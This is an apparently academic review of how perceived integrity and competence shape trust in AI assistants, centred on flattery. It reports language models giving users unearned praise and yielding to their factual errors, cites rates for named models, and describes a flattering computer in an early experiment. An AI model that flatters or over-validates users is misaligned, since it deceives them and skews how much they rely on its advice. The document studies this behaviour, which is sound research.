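# Integrity Cues and Competence Cues in How People Come to Trust AI

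## Two models of trust and the cues people read

People who ask an AI assistant for advice often cannot fully check the answer, so they judge the adviser as well as the advice. Psychologists who study how people judge one another have repeatedly found that people ask whether someone is able and whether that person is honest and well meaning. Researchers who study AI assistants use the same two questions. An assistant that communicates in text has no face to read, so much of the evidence people have is how it words its replies. A cue is an observable feature of a response, such as praise or a confident tone, from which people infer a trait.

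Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to use a $5,000 bonus to clear a credit card debt at 22 per cent interest or to invest it in a share index fund. The assistant replies, "Pay off the card first. No fund reliably earns 22 per cent a year." A second version of the reply opens with "What a brilliant question! You clearly have a gift for managing money" and then gives the same two sentences. The advice and reasoning are identical, so the reader has no new reason to think the assistant more or less skilled. The second reply is friendlier, and the reader may take that as goodwill. But the question was ordinary, and having a debt at 22 per cent doesn't suggest a gift for managing money. A reader who notices this has seen the assistant exaggerate to please, and may start to question the rest of the reply.

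Unearned praise of this sort is common. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tested language models on messages from simulated users and found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was concentrated in subjects without definite correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry.

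### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The older of the two models comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to distinguish trust from its causes and results, which earlier writers had tended to confuse with it. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them.

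This willingness depends on three perceptions of the other party. Ability means the skills that give someone influence in a particular domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains. Colleagues may trust a technical expert with an analysis but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, aside from any profit to itself. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without obligation or reward.

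Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles that you find acceptable. A company that consistently seeks profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but few of its customers would credit it with integrity, because they don't find that principle acceptable. People judge integrity from the consistency of past actions, reports from third parties, signs of a sense of justice, and whether words match deeds. The last of these cues matters most for flattery, which is praise beyond what the facts support.

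Mayer and colleagues return to the mentor example to show why the three perceptions should be distinguished. A highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind mentor who does not understand the company can seriously damage a career. A shortfall in any one perception can therefore undermine trust, though it doesn't have to. Mayer and colleagues leave open the case of a capable manager who treats other people badly but is loyal to one employee. That employee might conclude that there is nothing to fear, or might wonder when the manager will betray them too. A flattering AI assistant puts its user in a similar position because it is pleasant to the user but careless with the truth.

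A fourth input is the truster's general propensity to trust, which is stronger in some people than in others. It is the main influence on trust before the truster has any information about the other party, and it also affects how they weigh that information once they have it.

Trust then feeds action. Mayer and colleagues call the action "risk taking in relationship", meaning that one party does something that exposes it to the other, as when a supervisor hands over an important account. Whether this happens depends on a comparison:

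- trust = a function of perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and of propensity to trust
- the person takes the risk if trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation

Perceptions of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity rise before the next encounter if the risk turns out well and fall if it turns out badly.

In 1995 these propositions had not yet been tested. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tracked employees' trust in top management over 14 months, during which some employees received an appraisal system they found more acceptable. Trust rose, and the three perceptions statistically accounted for the link between employees' views of the appraisal system and their trust. These results support the first half of the model among people at work.

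Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from reputation and observation, while evidence of benevolence towards them takes time to build up. Signs of dishonesty should therefore weigh heavily in a single conversation with an unfamiliar assistant. Their definition of trust also covers only parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain. Someone who thinks of an assistant as being like the weather might care how often it is right but find the idea of its integrity irrelevant.

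### Warmth and competence

The second model began as an account of stereotypes. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, argued that people who meet a stranger or another group want to know what the others intend towards them and how capable they are of carrying it out. They called perceived good intent warmth and perceived capability competence. When nine samples of respondents rated social groups, many groups scored high on one dimension and low on the other. Respondents stereotyped elderly people, for example, as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent but not warm. These mixed ratings are hard to explain if people simply like or dislike a group, and they are the main reason for keeping two scales.

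*Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), a later review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, extended the model to individuals. Warmth includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, while competence includes intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy. In one study of 200 trait words that the review describes, the two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in overall evaluations, and warmth had the larger weight (0.58 against 0.42). People also seem to judge warmth first. When shown a face for a tenth of a second, they judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick explain this in evolutionary terms, arguing that a stranger's intentions matter more to survival than the stranger's ability to carry them out.

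The review's most useful point for understanding flattery is that people weigh good and bad acts differently when judging character and competence. Anyone can be nice when it suits them, so observers treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence of good character. They give much more weight to mean or dishonest behaviour, which has fewer innocent explanations. For competence the pattern is reversed: people treat one impressive performance as strong evidence of skill because they assume nobody can fake it, and an occasional blunder does little harm, as with the absent-minded professor. In the credit card example, this suggests that the compliment should improve a reader's view of the assistant's character only slightly, that a reader who sees it as false should lower their view by more, and that sound advice should keep the assistant's perceived competence high throughout.

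When people judge individuals rather than groups, however, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to rise together, though only modestly. Because of this halo effect, a compliment could make the assistant seem slightly cleverer as well as nicer. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) has already applied both dimensions to AI teammates.

### Friendly and honest are different things

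The models overlap a good deal. Ability corresponds to competence, and warmth covers both benevolence and integrity. However, Mayer and colleagues include ability in trustworthiness, since people should not depend on someone who means well but lacks skill. Fiske and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a warmth trait, separate from competence. So a participant who agrees with the statement "I trust this assistant" may be judging its skill, its honesty or both, and researchers cannot tell which from a single question.

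Combining benevolence and integrity works well for describing stereotypes but makes flattery much harder to study. *Group virtue* (Leach, Ellemers and Barreto, 2007) separated the two. When people were asked about groups they belonged to, some real and some created for the experiment, the positive traits formed three distinct clusters: competence, sociability and morality. Sociability means being friendly and likeable. *Are we good (enough)?* (Leach, 2014) later summarised morality as honesty and trustworthiness. Participants rated their group's morality as more important than its sociability or competence. In the two experiments that manipulated these qualities, only morality changed how proud people were of the group or how far they distanced themselves from it.

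| Mayer and colleagues | Fiske and colleagues | After the split of warmth | Expected effect of praise that the reader sees as unearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Competence | Competence | Little, apart from a halo |
| Benevolence | Warmth | Partly sociability, partly morality | Uncertain |
| Integrity | Warmth | Morality | Down |

Benevolence fits the newer model badly because it does not always accompany sociability. A blunt friend wishes you well, while a charming salesman may be indifferent to you. Warmth scales and benevolence scales therefore measure related but different things.

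Splitting warmth into friendliness and honesty matters because flattery may raise the first and lower the second. For example, readers might rate the plain reply 4 out of 7 for friendliness and 6 for honesty, and the praising reply 6 for friendliness and 4 for honesty. Both replies would then average 5 for warmth, and a researcher with only that score would report that praise made no difference.

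Readers do seem able to distinguish trust from sociability when they work from text alone. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had people rate how 1,633 sentences portray a person or group, with separate scales for trust, sociability and competence. One post, which asked believers to leave so that the grown-ups could continue a meeting, scored neutral on trust and at the bottom of the scale on sociability and competence. But these annotators rated the people described, while a reader of flattery has to judge the speaker. Leach and colleagues studied pride in one's own group. Neither project tested flattery, so the prediction that it raises sociability and lowers morality is an inference from the models.

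There are reasons to doubt the inference. Much of people's distaste for human flatterers comes from the flatterers' motives. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe flattery between people as excessive and often strategic praise that serves the flatterer, and they point out that an AI system has no career to advance. They also cite studies in which people responded warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognised it as insincere. According to research reviewed by Vennemeyer and colleagues (2026), users generally do not see an AI's praise as strategic. If suspicion of a motive is what damages integrity, people might accept compliments from an assistant that would make them distrust a colleague. But integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it also depends on whether words match deeds, and users can notice a mismatch without suspecting a motive.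 They may also attribute a motive to the company that built the assistant. Experiments are needed to find out which reading people adopt, because the models do not settle it.

### From trust to reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the AI, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice or continuing to use it when making decisions. Mayer and colleagues had already stressed this difference and called for measuring willingness with surveys and risk-taking by observing what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI and describes how trust and reliance can diverge. One person may trust a system highly because it aligns with them, without ever examining its advice, while another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

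Whether a loss of trust changes behavior also depends on how trust compares with perceived risk. For example, flattery might lower a user's trust from 7 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the perceived risk of the decision is 3 on the same scale, the user follows the advice both before and after the drop. If it is 6, the user stops following the advice. The same loss of trust would therefore go undetected in an experiment about trivia but show up in one with real money at stake, so it makes sense to check the stakes before reading much into a null result.

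Most experiments on reliance use a simple sequence: the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Where the answers are distinct options, a common measure is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as follows:

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

If a participant answers 20 questions, initially disagrees with the AI on 8, and switches to the AI's answer on 6 of those after seeing its advice, her switch fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. If she keeps her other answers, she ends up matching the AI on 18 of the 20 questions, but 12 of those answers matched before she saw any advice, so counting all the matches would exaggerate the AI's influence. When each participant makes only one decision, the switch fraction is the share of initially disagreeing participants who switch to the AI's answer.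 The switch fraction varies widely with the setting. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants who saw advice from three AIs had average switch fractions between 0.56 and 0.84, depending on the task, when the AIs agreed with one another, and between 0.28 and 0.44 when they did not.

Numerical estimates need something finer, because people often move part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends weight of advice as the measure that extends to such cases. The formula, as *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives it, is:

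weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a participant values a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $340,000, the weight of advice is 40,000/100,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 1 means the participant adopted it fully, and a negative value means the participant moved away from it. When the first answer is already close to the advice, a small revision can produce a very large ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops cases where the gap was under five units and cuts the ratios off at 0 and 1. In the remaining forecasts, participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

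Neither measure accounts for the quality of the advice, so a person who follows every wrong answer scores as high as one who follows every right one. Researchers need further measures to judge whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is.

### Praise is separate from agreement

The credit card example keeps the advice fixed and changes only the wording around it. In everyday talk about AI "sycophancy", people rarely separate the two. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with, or validation of, the user, and it may be in a reply's content, its style or both. An ingratiating style is wording meant to please, such as praise, eagerness and flattery, whatever the advice says. Du and colleagues use "ingratiation" more broadly to include conspicuous agreement.

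Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely, so a finding about "sycophantic AI" may have nothing to do with flattery. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found 44 about models giving way to a user's factual or logical errors and 12 about explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work. They also report that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark built around factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one built around social validation.

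*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether praise and agreement share a mechanism in language models. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model can agree or give the correct answer of 6, and in either case it can also call the user brilliant. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged a model's internal activations on examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average for examples without it, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for agreement (cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical). Adding the praise direction to the activations produced more praise and left agreement almost unchanged. These results concern models, not readers, but they mean that a developer could in principle remove the flattery without changing the advice,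 or the reverse.

Experiments on people also need to separate agreement from ingratiating style. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) isolates agreement by giving its affirming and neutral assistants identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varying only how they respond to participants' views. A test of ingratiating style has to hold the advice constant and vary the tone. If both change, a rise in reliance could come from the compliments or from the pleasure of hearing one's own opinion repeated.

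Some praise is deserved, of course, and deserved praise gives no reason to doubt anyone's honesty. Vennemeyer and colleagues' 2026 framework scores only the excess:

excess praise = the larger of 0 and (praise given − praise warranted)

The better a user's contribution is relative to what one would expect of that user, the more praise it warrants. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a sum but sounds odd when the user is an engineer. People differ somewhat, however, on how much praise is excessive. When two teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged whether responses contained excessive praise, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some readers will see a compliment as flattery and others will see it as good manners, which should weaken any average effect of praise on perceived integrity.

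### The hypothesis in two parts

The idea under examination is that flattery makes an assistant seem less honest while people go on using its advice as before. It consists of two claims:

- **(a)** An ingratiating style lowers the assistant's perceived integrity.
- **(b)** An ingratiating style leaves people's reliance on its advice unchanged.

Either claim can fail without the other. Claim (a) fails if readers dismiss compliments as the way chatbots normally write, or if they see no one behind the words who could be honest or dishonest. Reliance might still stay the same in that case, because nothing relevant had changed. Claim (b) fails if reliance falls or rises. Readers who doubt the assistant's honesty may discount its advice, or they may like being praised and follow the advice more.

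The two claims also need different evidence. A clear drop in integrity ratings is enough to support (a). Claim (b) is that there is no effect, and a small experiment that finds no significant difference in switch fraction or weight of advice may have been too imprecise to detect one. To support (b), a study has to measure reliance precisely enough to rule out any change that would matter. Even then, an average effect of zero could hide two groups of users, one put off by the flattery and the other won over by it.

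## Which perceptions of an AI predict trust in it

If flattery makes an assistant seem less honest, the effect on trust depends on how much people base their trust on honesty. Researchers have studied why people trust AI in two ways. Some ask people to rate an AI on several traits and check which ratings correlate with higher trust. Others make an AI seem kinder or more skilled and test whether people then trust it more.

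### Ability, benevolence and integrity in a chatbot

Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, applied Mayer and colleagues' model to chatbots in two pilot studies with 313 participants and a main study with 1,001. Participants saw example conversations between users and a fictional chatbot called Conversea, then imagined using it themselves. The researchers measured how able, benevolent and honest Conversea seemed, how human it seemed, how much participants trusted it and how readily they trusted smart technology in general. They also measured whether participants intended to use Conversea and would tell it personal information.

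People who saw the chatbot Conversea as trustworthy tended to trust it, and those who trusted it were more willing to use it and confide in it. Of the three perceptions, only ability and integrity predicted trust. Benevolence mattered less as long as the other two were present, according to Kern (2025) in *Conversing with chatbots*, published by the University of Basel, where Lalot and Bertram work. Seeing the chatbot as human-like also predicted trust, as did a general tendency to trust smart technology.

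In this kind of analysis, integrity predicts trust if, among people who gave the chatbot similar scores for ability and benevolence, those who gave it higher integrity scores also tended to trust it more. If nearly everyone who found Conversea honest also found it kind, only the few who rated the two differently could show what kindness adds, and benevolence might look unimportant even if people cared about it. Causation could also run from trust to integrity scores, because people who already trust a chatbot may rate its integrity higher. Lalot and Bertram experimentally varied personalisation, not honesty.

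People may also infer an AI's character from its competence. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants and found that those who read about a more intelligent AI also expected it to be more moral. Some trust that seems to be based on integrity may therefore begin with an impression of competence.

The personalised version of Conversea addressed the user by name and referred to previous conversations. Participants rated it as more able, more benevolent and more human-like than the impersonal version, and they were more willing to use it. Their ratings of its integrity and their trust in it were not significantly higher. This fits the idea that benevolence does little for trust without added integrity. It is harder to reconcile with the finding about ability, since perceived ability rose without a significant rise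 in trust. Perhaps the rise in perceived ability was too small to have a detectable effect.

Lalot and Bertram's analysis suggests that people were keener to use the personalised chatbot, despite trusting it no more, because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in something that is not human. This is probably their most important result for the question of flattery, because it suggests that a pleasing style could attract users without earning their trust. But praise can exaggerate, whereas using someone's name makes no claim that could be false. Also, nobody in the study had to accept or reject Conversea's advice, so the result concerns intentions and not reliance.

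### The objection that software cannot have integrity

A sceptic could reply that a chatbot has no principles to keep, so ratings of its integrity don't measure anything. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can really trust an AI. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Trusting people, as opposed to merely relying on them, means expecting them to act from good will or to respond to a commitment. Software, like a chair, has no such motives, so on this view people who say they trust a chatbot are only relying on it and using the wrong word. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to decades of philosophical analysis of trust and to the premise that trust has to involve a human.

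The objection may well be right about the concept, but people can misapply a concept and still act on the result. Everett and colleagues treat what people do as a separate question. They describe a study in which participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. These participants evidently did not class AI with the rain in Mayer and colleagues' example.

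Earlier evidence is consistent with this. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) asked 30 people to what extent several AI systems, including a virtual assistant, had intentions, goals and a mind of their own. They rated the AI systems higher than everyday tools with similar uses. In a second sample of 30, people said they would be more likely to be polite to the AI systems than to the tools, although they felt no more grateful to them. These samples are small, but a third sample of 30 gave similar answers when asked how other people should treat AI.

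A more practical version of the objection is that people who rate a chatbot's honesty are really judging the company behind it. There is a good case that they should. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) proposes thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys them. If a salesman praises every customer because his employer requires it, the praise is better evidence about the employer than about him.

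Lalot told Kern that participants attributed the traits "to the AI directly, not just to the company behind it". This shows that people are willing to apply the idea of integrity to a chatbot, and their integrity ratings were not arbitrary, since they were related to trust. It does not show that the chatbot has any integrity, and Lalot's "not just" means the company may have mattered too. An invented chatbot is also easier to judge separately from its maker. Conversea had no history, while someone using a well-known assistant may have read a good deal about the company behind it.

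Lalot also said that participants thought of the AI as if it were an independent entity. Other studies suggest that this is only partly true. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and gave the AI systems only low to moderate agency, meaning a capacity to plan and act. People may also judge AI as a group, rather than the individual assistant or its maker. In *The AI Double Standard*, a two-part study from 2024, 720 participants learned about the actions of a chatbot or a human assistant. After an immoral action, they thought that the assistant was less moral, and so were all chatbots or all human assistants. In the second part, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the agent a name and called it simply an AI or a human. The bad impression still spread from one AI to others, but no longer from one human to others.

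A direct test would keep the chatbot's replies the same and vary what participants learn about its maker. It could use a questionnaire on trust in automation, listed by Everett and colleagues, that has a separate score for the developers' intentions, with items such as "The developers are trustworthy". Where users place the blame could affect what they do next, since a user who thinks that one assistant flatters can switch to another, but a user who concludes that all AI flatters has no reason to.

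### Experiments that vary warmth and competence

Early studies using Fiske and colleagues' two dimensions, warmth and competence, covered AI systems that now look rather limited. McKee, Bai and Fiske ran nine studies with 3,300 people in all, on systems such as Siri, Netflix recommendations, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Go program AlphaGo. In one study, 99 people wrote freely about their impressions, and software counted the words related to each dimension. On average, 9.4% of an impression concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. The word lists for warmth included both morality and sociability. Across the later studies, people saw systems as warmer when the systems' aims matched human interests, and as more competent when the systems worked without human direction.

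The last study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. People's judgements of a learning system's warmth and competence predicted how willing they were to cooperate with it. The study established that both dimensions apply to AI, but it tested a game-playing agent rather than an assistant that gives advice in words.

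In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) manipulated both traits and recruited 400 US residents to play a trust game. The participant starts with 10 tokens, each worth a penny, and chooses how many to send to another player, who also starts with 10. The experimenter triples the tokens sent, and the other player can then return any number or none. If the participant sends all 10, the other player has 40 and can double the participant's stake by returning 20, or keep everything.

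Before playing, participants read a short description of the other player. It said that this was either a human or an AI agent, with a skill rating of either 1/10 or 10/10. It was also either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". Participants then sent these average amounts:

| | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
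| Wants what's best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Participants sent less to AI agents (4.89 tokens) than to humans (5.58), but the table shows that the whole gap came from the self-interested players. Describing the AI as well meaning increased the amount sent by 2.85 tokens, about twice the increase for a human. Skill had a much smaller effect, with participants sending 5.56 tokens to highly skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth when the other player was an AI, but they found the opposite.

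The researchers suggest that a self-interested AI makes people fear that machines will turn against them, but they have not tested this. A more modest explanation is that people give an unknown human more benefit of the doubt than an AI. *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions* (2025), by the same researchers, found that participants rated humans above AI agents on competence and especially on warmth. The extra penalty for a self-interested AI was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it needs replication.

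The larger problem is that the other player only has to decide how much to give back, and being generous takes no skill. A high skill rating therefore gives the participant little reason to send more. It might even have given a reason to send less when the other player was an opponent, although the results show no sign of this. Everett and colleagues add that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do, so it is unclear what participants thought the AI would want with their tokens.

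Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, mostly around 20 years old, hold more than 2,000 conversations with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each person was assigned biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice as a topic. For 58 participants, the researchers told the chatbot how much warmth and how much competence to show, setting each separately to minimal, medium or maximal. The other 57 talked to a chatbot that varied in empathy. After every two conversations, participants answered questions on seven-point scales, including "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

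Both traits raised trust, but competence raised it almost four times as much. Here is how much each rating changed when the chatbot went from minimal to maximal warmth or competence:

| Rating | Effect of warmth | Effect of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustration | −0.74 | −2.16 |
| Similarity to the user | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Closeness to the user | +0.76 | +0.41 |
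| Human-likeness | +1.31 | No significant effect |

The comparison somewhat favors competence. A cold chatbot can still answer the question, but one told to be minimally competent presumably answers poorly. Going from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, while going from medium to maximal added only 0.34. For warmth, the second step added almost nothing. People choosing among today's leading assistants rarely have to choose between a competent system and an incompetent one, so the full 2.31-point effect probably overstates how much competence would sway them.

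Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, and they connect this with sycophancy. The evidence for this is weak. They found no significant interaction between warmth and competence in their effect on human-likeness (p = 0.154), and warmth reduced frustration overall. Their chatbot was also warm in a general sense and was not instructed to praise people more than they deserved.

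*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a third design, in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's tone and its moral recommendation separately. The 447 participants, from an online panel in China, each discussed personal stress with the chatbot for about six minutes, or twenty turns. For some the chatbot was caring and used emojis, and for others it was formal, logical and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma in which people might either die or suffer some lesser harm. The chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm at all. Participants rated how capable it seemed of moral choice and moral feeling, and how trustworthy it was in competence, benevolence and integrity.

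Tone alone had little influence on whether the chatbot seemed capable of moral choice or moral feeling, but its effect depended on the stakes. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral agency and feeling, particularly when it recommended the smaller harm. Zhang concluded that an AI's style has to fit the seriousness of the situation.

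Dolan reports the effect on trustworthiness only as a whole, so it is unclear whether the warm tone made the chatbot seem more honest or only kinder. The experiment also compared a warm tone with a formal one and had no neutral version. Where the warm chatbot did better, its warmth may have helped, or the other chatbot's formality may have put people off, especially after a conversation about their personal stress.

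### Why warmth matters more in some studies than in others

These results partly conflict. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that warmth matters much more than competence, while Kadambi and colleagues compared the same two dimensions and found the reverse. Lalot and Bertram found that goodwill matters less than integrity and ability. This is compatible with Samson and Zaleskiewicz's result because warmth includes integrity, so warmth as a whole can matter more than competence even if goodwill alone matters less.

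Perhaps the researchers meant different things by warmth. Samson and Zaleskiewicz told participants that the other player wanted what was best for them, which is close to the definition of benevolence. To check whether this had worked, they averaged ratings of "friendly" and "trustworthy", which were highly correlated (r = 0.79). So participants who heard only about goodwill also concluded that the player was trustworthy. That was sensible in this game, since a player who wants the best for you will return your money. Kadambi and colleagues defined warmth even more broadly in their instructions, as friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity.

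Kadambi and colleagues found a small warmth effect even though their definition of warmth included both honesty and friendliness, which suggests that mixing the two is not the main reason for large warmth effects. However, their participants may not have judged warmth that broadly. The chatbot's replies were at most eight sentences long, which is enough to sound friendly but leaves little chance to prove sincerity, and the question about warmth gave "friendly" as its example. The experiment may therefore have tested mainly the sociable side of warmth, which Leach and colleagues separate from morality. Mixed scales make it hard to tell which part of warmth produced the effect, but they do not explain why the effect was large in one experiment and small in the other.

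People seem to give most weight to whichever trait will decide how things turn out for them, and that trait depends on the task. In a trust game, the outcome depends on the other player's intentions. When someone asks a chatbot about biology, a kind but wrong answer is useless. Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite a study in which people solved a chess puzzle with a teammate, a task where skill clearly matters. Participants trusted highly competent teammates more than less competent ones, and AI teammates more than human ones.

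Comparisons between separate experiments are weak evidence because the experiments differ in many ways. Zhang and Zhao's result is more persuasive, since the same tone had different effects within one study when only the situation changed. Everett and colleagues also describe a study of 20 AI systems in which both performance and morality were related to trust in every case, but to different degrees. Performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps, and morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. A meta-analysis they cite found that performance predicted trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. Honesty and goodwill may therefore matter more for trust in chatbots, though this finding does not show which of the two accounts for the difference.

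Kadambi and colleagues found some evidence against the task explanation. Taking the topic into account barely improved their predictions, and trust was much the same for personal and factual subjects, though they might have expected warmth to matter more for relationship advice than for biology. However, only 12 to 16 people in the relevant group discussed each topic, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is safer to say that how much each perception matters changes between tasks as different as a money game and a biology lesson than to assume that it changes with every subject.

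The effects of warmth and competence also depend on which outcome researchers measure, and Kadambi and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence of this. The same people talked to the same chatbots, yet competence had the larger effect on trust and usefulness while warmth had the larger effect on closeness and human-likeness. Similarly, personalising Lalot and Bertram's chatbot raised people's willingness to use it but not their trust in it. In another study that Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite, most participants chose a highly warm system over a highly competent one. Warmth may have different effects on whether people choose an assistant, trust it and follow its advice.

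The gap between attitude and behaviour also appears when people compare AI with human advisers. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. The AI would have seemed less influential if the study had used only a questionnaire.

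The task and the outcome therefore explain the conflict better than the scales do. Mixed scales are still a serious problem for research on flattery. According to Everett and colleagues, one widely used trust scale counts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" toward the same total. They describe another questionnaire, the multi-dimensional measure of trust, which gives separate scores for performance trust (reliability and capability) and moral trust (sincerity and ethical conduct).

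None of these experiments varied an assistant's honesty while holding its friendliness and skill constant, so the evidence that integrity itself drives trust in chatbots is still mainly Lalot and Bertram's correlations. If people do weigh traits by what the task requires, flattery should reduce trust least where users can see for themselves that the advice is good. The reader with the credit card debt can compare 22 per cent with what a fund is likely to earn, even if the assistant flatters their financial skill. Someone who asks an assistant whether to buy its maker's premium subscription has much less information to check the advice against and must depend more on the assistant's honesty, so a false compliment should reduce their trust more.

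## How people rate flattering and over-validating responses

A false compliment can only reduce trust if people notice that it is false and hold it against whoever gave it. Psychologists have studied when this happens between people since the 1960s. In 2026, two research teams asked people to rate chatbot replies that flatter or over-validate (endorse the user's view more strongly than the facts justify). These studies come close to testing claim (a), that an ingratiating style lowers an assistant's perceived integrity.

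### Why praise can count against the flatterer

Much of this research goes back to the social psychologist Edward Jones's 1964 book on ingratiation, which he defined as behaviour "illicitly designed" to make a particular person find you more attractive. It includes flattery, agreeing with the other person's opinions and presenting yourself in a good light. It is illicit because the professed aim differs from the real one. A colleague who admires your report and one who wants a favour may praise it in the same words, so you have to guess at the motive. Jones warned that a flatterer whose motive shows "loses ground and suffers from the attempt" (quoted in Hamilton, 1983, *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*).

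Observers easily recognise flattery of a more powerful person because the flatterer's dependence makes them think of ulterior motives, according to Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) found that people who were pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates struck participants as extremely dislikeable and "slimy". The pleasantness towards superiors had already made participants suspicious, and the unpleasantness towards subordinates confirmed the suspicion. *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999) found that, even without such confirmation, its 129 participants gave people less credit for likeable behaviour when it was aimed at a superior.

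Those participants judged the behaviour from outside, but people who receive praise can be suspicious too. Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018), in *Poisoned Praise*, led 121 students to believe they were the boss, subordinate or equal of a fictitious partner, who then praised something they had written. Bosses were the most inclined to attribute the praise to the partner's motives, such as wanting to be liked, rather than to their own creativity or personality. Participants who discounted the praise this way also rated the partner higher on a list of negative traits that included "fake". The direct effect of being the boss on those ratings was only marginally significant (p = 0.077). In a second experiment, discounting the feedback led bosses to think worse of the partner when it was praise, but not when it was neutral.

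Someone using an AI assistant is in some ways like the boss in this experiment, because the user gives the instructions and can replace the assistant. But users never see the assistant being rude to an underling, so they don't get the kind of confirmation Vonk's participants got. They might get a different kind, for instance by submitting a deliberately bad essay and seeing the assistant praise it as warmly as a good one.

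### Flattery that worked anyway

Early evidence on computers is much more favourable to flattery. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. Even so, they felt better, rated their own performance higher and viewed the interaction and the computer more favourably than people who received generic feedback. They responded much like people who received sincere praise.

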